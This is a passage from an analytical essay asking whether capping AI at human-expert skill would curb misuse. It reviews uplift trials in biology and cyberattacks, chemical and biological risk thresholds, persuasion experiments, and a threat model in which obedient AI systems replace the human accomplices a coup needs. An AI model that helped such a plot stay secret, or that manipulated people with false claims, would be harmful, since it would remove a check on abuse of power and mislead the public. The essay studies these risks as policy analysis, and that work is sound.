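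They therefore fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks together, and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence, the estimate is 1.3 (95 percent interval 0.69 to 2.35). People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure before failing.

If these ratios applied to the novice in the table, AI would raise their chance of success from 0.1 percent to about 0.13 percent, or to 0.24 percent at the top of the interval, whereas the table gives 20 percent. The comparison is rough because the trial measured different tasks with a much higher starting rate, but the table's 200-fold gain is still much larger than the trial's 1.3-fold gain.

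In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, one of the trial's authors recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Participants in the trial could use o3 and other models, but this hardly helped them finish.

Novices gain much more when the whole task is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also outscored experts who used only the internet on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

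Even on paper, though, novices seem to waste much of the AI's help. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that on one test of practical judgement, experts averaged 22 percent, novices with AI averaged 28 percent, and the latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 percent. Newer models may explain some of the gap between the last two results, but it suggests that the novices often asked the wrong questions or didn't recognize the right answers.

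Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested something very close to a competence cap in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They tested whether a model's instructions were as good as those of a teacher with a doctorate who is used to explaining the subject to beginners. Separately, they tested whether people with a little training wrote better plans with the model than with a search engine. Expert graders, who didn't know which plans had involved AI, compared the results in four kinds of threat.

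The model-assisted plans sometimes reached the standard of expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement in only one of the four kinds of plan. So a system can give expert-level instruction without making its users much more capable than a search engine does. The study covered only written plans, and carrying them out would have been harder than writing them.

Results in computer security are also modest, even though nobody has to handle anything physical. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* compared people at several skill levels, half of them using AI. At every level, AI generally gave no statistically significant benefit for completing a whole operation, and almost nobody completed the harder operations with or without it. RAND found only limited evidence that novices benefited more than others. The newest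 models in the study were from 2025, though, and Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5, from June 2026, scores far higher than its earlier Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw).

### Would stronger models help more?

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. Their participants often got wrong answers from the models, particularly for steps that required careful analysis on a computer. Newer models might get those steps right.

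*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined this through the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. One step, choosing materials from a list and deciding how to combine them, needs no manual skill. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with AI as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them went on to succeed at that task, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

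The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for people with a workable approach was 41 percent, compared with 21 percent for all 56.

If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and 41 percent of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better with their hands, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed anyway.

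They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

A competence cap wouldn't prevent this improvement. The novices in 2025 were held back partly by advice that was worse than an expert's. A specialist would presumably have chosen the right materials, so a system limited to a specialist's level may choose them too.

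Other obstacles would remain. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Two fifths of the people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A human expert at the bench would have seen what they were doing wrong, so a skilled human could help much more than an AI with the same knowledge. This advantage would shrink if users learned to show the AI more, or if automated equipment did the manual work.

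The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Such obstacles may explain why forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high. But forecasts about uplift deserve some caution, because experts and experienced forecasters who didn't yet know the trial's results predicted that 27 percent of the people with AI and 12 percent of the others would finish the core sequence, and both figures were far too high.

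### Experts may gain more than labour

Novices fail to use much of the information an AI can provide, but specialists can ask better questions and notice wrong answers. In Anthropic's 2026 tests for Claude Mythos Preview, 33 biologists with doctorates worked on protocols with either AI or only the internet. Those with AI scored 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others scored 0.37, though even the best protocols were not fully workable.

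OpenAI had seen a similar pattern with GPT-4 in 2024. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts improved by 0.88 points with the model and students by 0.25. Neither improvement was statistically significant, so this is weak evidence against the assumption that expert-level help is useless to an expert.

The AI in these tests may have been better than the experts at some parts of the work, in which case capping it at human level would remove some of the gain. But much of the gain could come from help in neighbouring fields or from a second opinion. The cap would leave those benefits in place, because a skilled colleague could provide both.

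Experts may gain less from AI in physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps less in the laboratory.

### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's safety policy distinguishes two kinds of chemical and biological risk, which shows what a human-level cap could do. The notes *CB Threat Models* summarize the first, CB-1, as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use existing weapons. The second, CB-2, concerns weapons that nobody has made before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a model now reaches CB-2 if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the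 development of a new weapon.

Known weapons are, by definition, within human ability. CB-1 is about passing the knowledge from specialists who already have it to people who don't. A system that performs only as well as those specialists can still pass it on, so a competence cap offers almost no protection against CB-1. The harm bound could help, but only if successful attempts are extremely rare in the base distribution.

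A cap would help more against new weapons. If no human could design a particular weapon, a system that never exceeds human ability couldn't either. But the threshold for CB-2 refers to the best human specialists, so a system capped at the level of the best people in the world could still reach it. To prevent that, a developer would have to set the cap well below them, at the level of an ordinary professional. Even that might not be enough, because many ordinary professionals working together sometimes accomplish what none of them could alone.

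A cap protects only against something Anthropic thinks its models can't yet do. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2, and it has since given Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections. These decisions are partly precautionary, so they aren't evidence that a novice has made anything dangerous with these models. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability.

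New weapons may soon be within reach. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, its more powerful model from June 2026, didn't cross the CB-2 threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later came to the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR points out that the decision depends heavily on evaluations run by people, which are slow to repeat for every new model.

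A cap would therefore matter most to a well-resourced organization that wants something no specialist can supply, and much less to a person with a science degree who wants a weapon that other people already know how to make. Anthropic already applies protections against the second risk.

### Persuasion, where the cap would already bind

A cap changes an AI's behaviour only if the AI would otherwise outperform a skilled human. Test scores suggest that AI already does so on some expert questions. The evidence is stronger for persuasion, which a misusing operator could use for fraud or disinformation.

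*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a text conversation moved people's opinions on British political issues. The AI's human competitors included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic.

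| Persuader | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | 13.9 points |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In a test with real money, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

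If a cap held the AI to the level of the coached debaters, its effect would fall from 13.9 points to 9.7, which is still twice the effect of an ordinary person. An operator with ordinary powers of persuasion would therefore keep more than half of what the AI adds to their own ability.

It is also unclear whether limiting the AI's skill would remove its advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the advantage came mostly from how much information the AI could put into a conversation. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters.

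A quantilizer's behavior would depend on what its developer counted as a human action. A 300-word reply full of statistics is rare if the base distribution covers what people type in a live chat, but common if it covers anything people write, because a person can easily produce one in an afternoon. Each message would then be within human ability, but no human could write them one after another in a live conversation.

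False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, so an operator would lose little persuasive power by lying. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues add that persuading people on a large scale also requires getting them to talk to the AI, and their participants were paid volunteers who typically talked for 14 minutes.

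### Couldn't a misuser simply hire somebody?

A defender of the cap could argue that an operator with money can already hire a human specialist, so an AI that is no better than a specialist gives them nothing new.

It is hard to hire a specialist to help with a crime. The specialist may refuse or go to the police. One who accepts wants to be paid, needs time to do the work and knows enough afterwards to blackmail the operator. An AI with the same skill may have none of these drawbacks, so it can help the operator a great deal even if it never does anything that a human couldn't.

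Suppose one specialist in a thousand would agree to the harmful task, and one in twenty of those who refuse would report the request. An operator keeps asking until somebody either accepts or reports them. The chance that they find a willing specialist first is

0.001/(0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05),

or about 2 percent. If the specialist then succeeds one time in five, the operator's overall chance is 0.4 percent. A system with exactly the same skill that never refuses or reports anyone gives them 20 percent, which is fifty times as high.

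The result is very different for work that more specialists would accept. If one specialist in ten would accept, the operator finds a willing one first about 69 percent of the time and has an overall chance of success of about 14 percent. The AI then raises that chance by less than half. So the reply is persuasive for routine fraud or breaking into an ordinary computer system, where willing people are not hard to find, but not for the catastrophic harms that almost all specialists would refuse.

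An operator can deceive the specialists they hire by dividing a project into pieces that look innocent and giving each to a different person, or by inventing a respectable purpose for the whole. A larger share of specialists would then accept the work, and a smaller share would report anything. But dividing the work convincingly takes some expertise, which novices are the least likely to have.

States and large organizations can get skilled help more easily because they can train their own specialists, keep the work secret by law and persuade staff that it serves their country. For them, hiring is a close substitute for a human-level AI, which is consistent with the small gain in the table of three operators.

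A hired specialist can also do the work personally. The laboratory trial suggests that advice alone helps much less, so for physical tasks a human accomplice may be far more useful than an AI with the same knowledge. But for persuasion, the evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that an operator could not hire anyone as effective as an uncapped AI. The fundraisers hired for that study cost £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation.

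Finally, using an AI isn't necessarily more private than hiring somebody. An accomplice may keep quiet out of greed or fear, whereas a company that runs an AI can record every request. If the company monitors those records well, an operator might be safer with the accomplice. Running the model on the operator's own computers would remove that advantage, but it would also remove any limit built into the system.

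### When needing other people is itself a safeguard

The need for human help protects the public most when a project requires many people. Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and those people can refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought studies how a small group could use AI to seize power without their help. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies would be best placed to try it.

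Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of exposing it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If AI systems take over 90 of the jobs and never expose the plot, only ten people could talk, and the chance of secrecy rises to about 60 percent. The cap would permit all 90 systems, because they do jobs that people already do and don't have to do them any better.

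Davidson is mainly concerned with AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategic planning and cyber offence. A cap would help with that part of the danger, since plotters could no longer rely on superhuman strategy, but they could still use AI in place of people whose help they would otherwise need.

That dependence may never have been much of a safeguard. Many coups have succeeded with human soldiers, and people have carried out terrible orders out of fear, ambition or conviction. The 5 percent chance of exposure is also based on the assumption that each person decides independently, but people often obey when they see others obeying. The need for human cooperation may therefore be a weak check where a coup is most likely. But where people have the courage to refuse, replacing them with obedient machines removes a protection that limiting the machines' skill can't restore.

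Another answer, which Davidson suggested on a Future of Life Institute podcast, is to build AI systems that follow the law and their company's rules instead of the commands of a chief executive or president, and that report suspicious activity. Such a system could refuse orders as a conscientious official would, and perhaps more reliably.

A quantilizer doesn't refuse or report misuse on its own, because it discards refusals when they don't serve the operator's goal. A provider would have to put the decision to refuse or report outside the ranking, where the operator's utility function can't affect it. The reports would also have to reach several powerful people, as Davidson proposes, since the head of the company or the government may be planning the coup.
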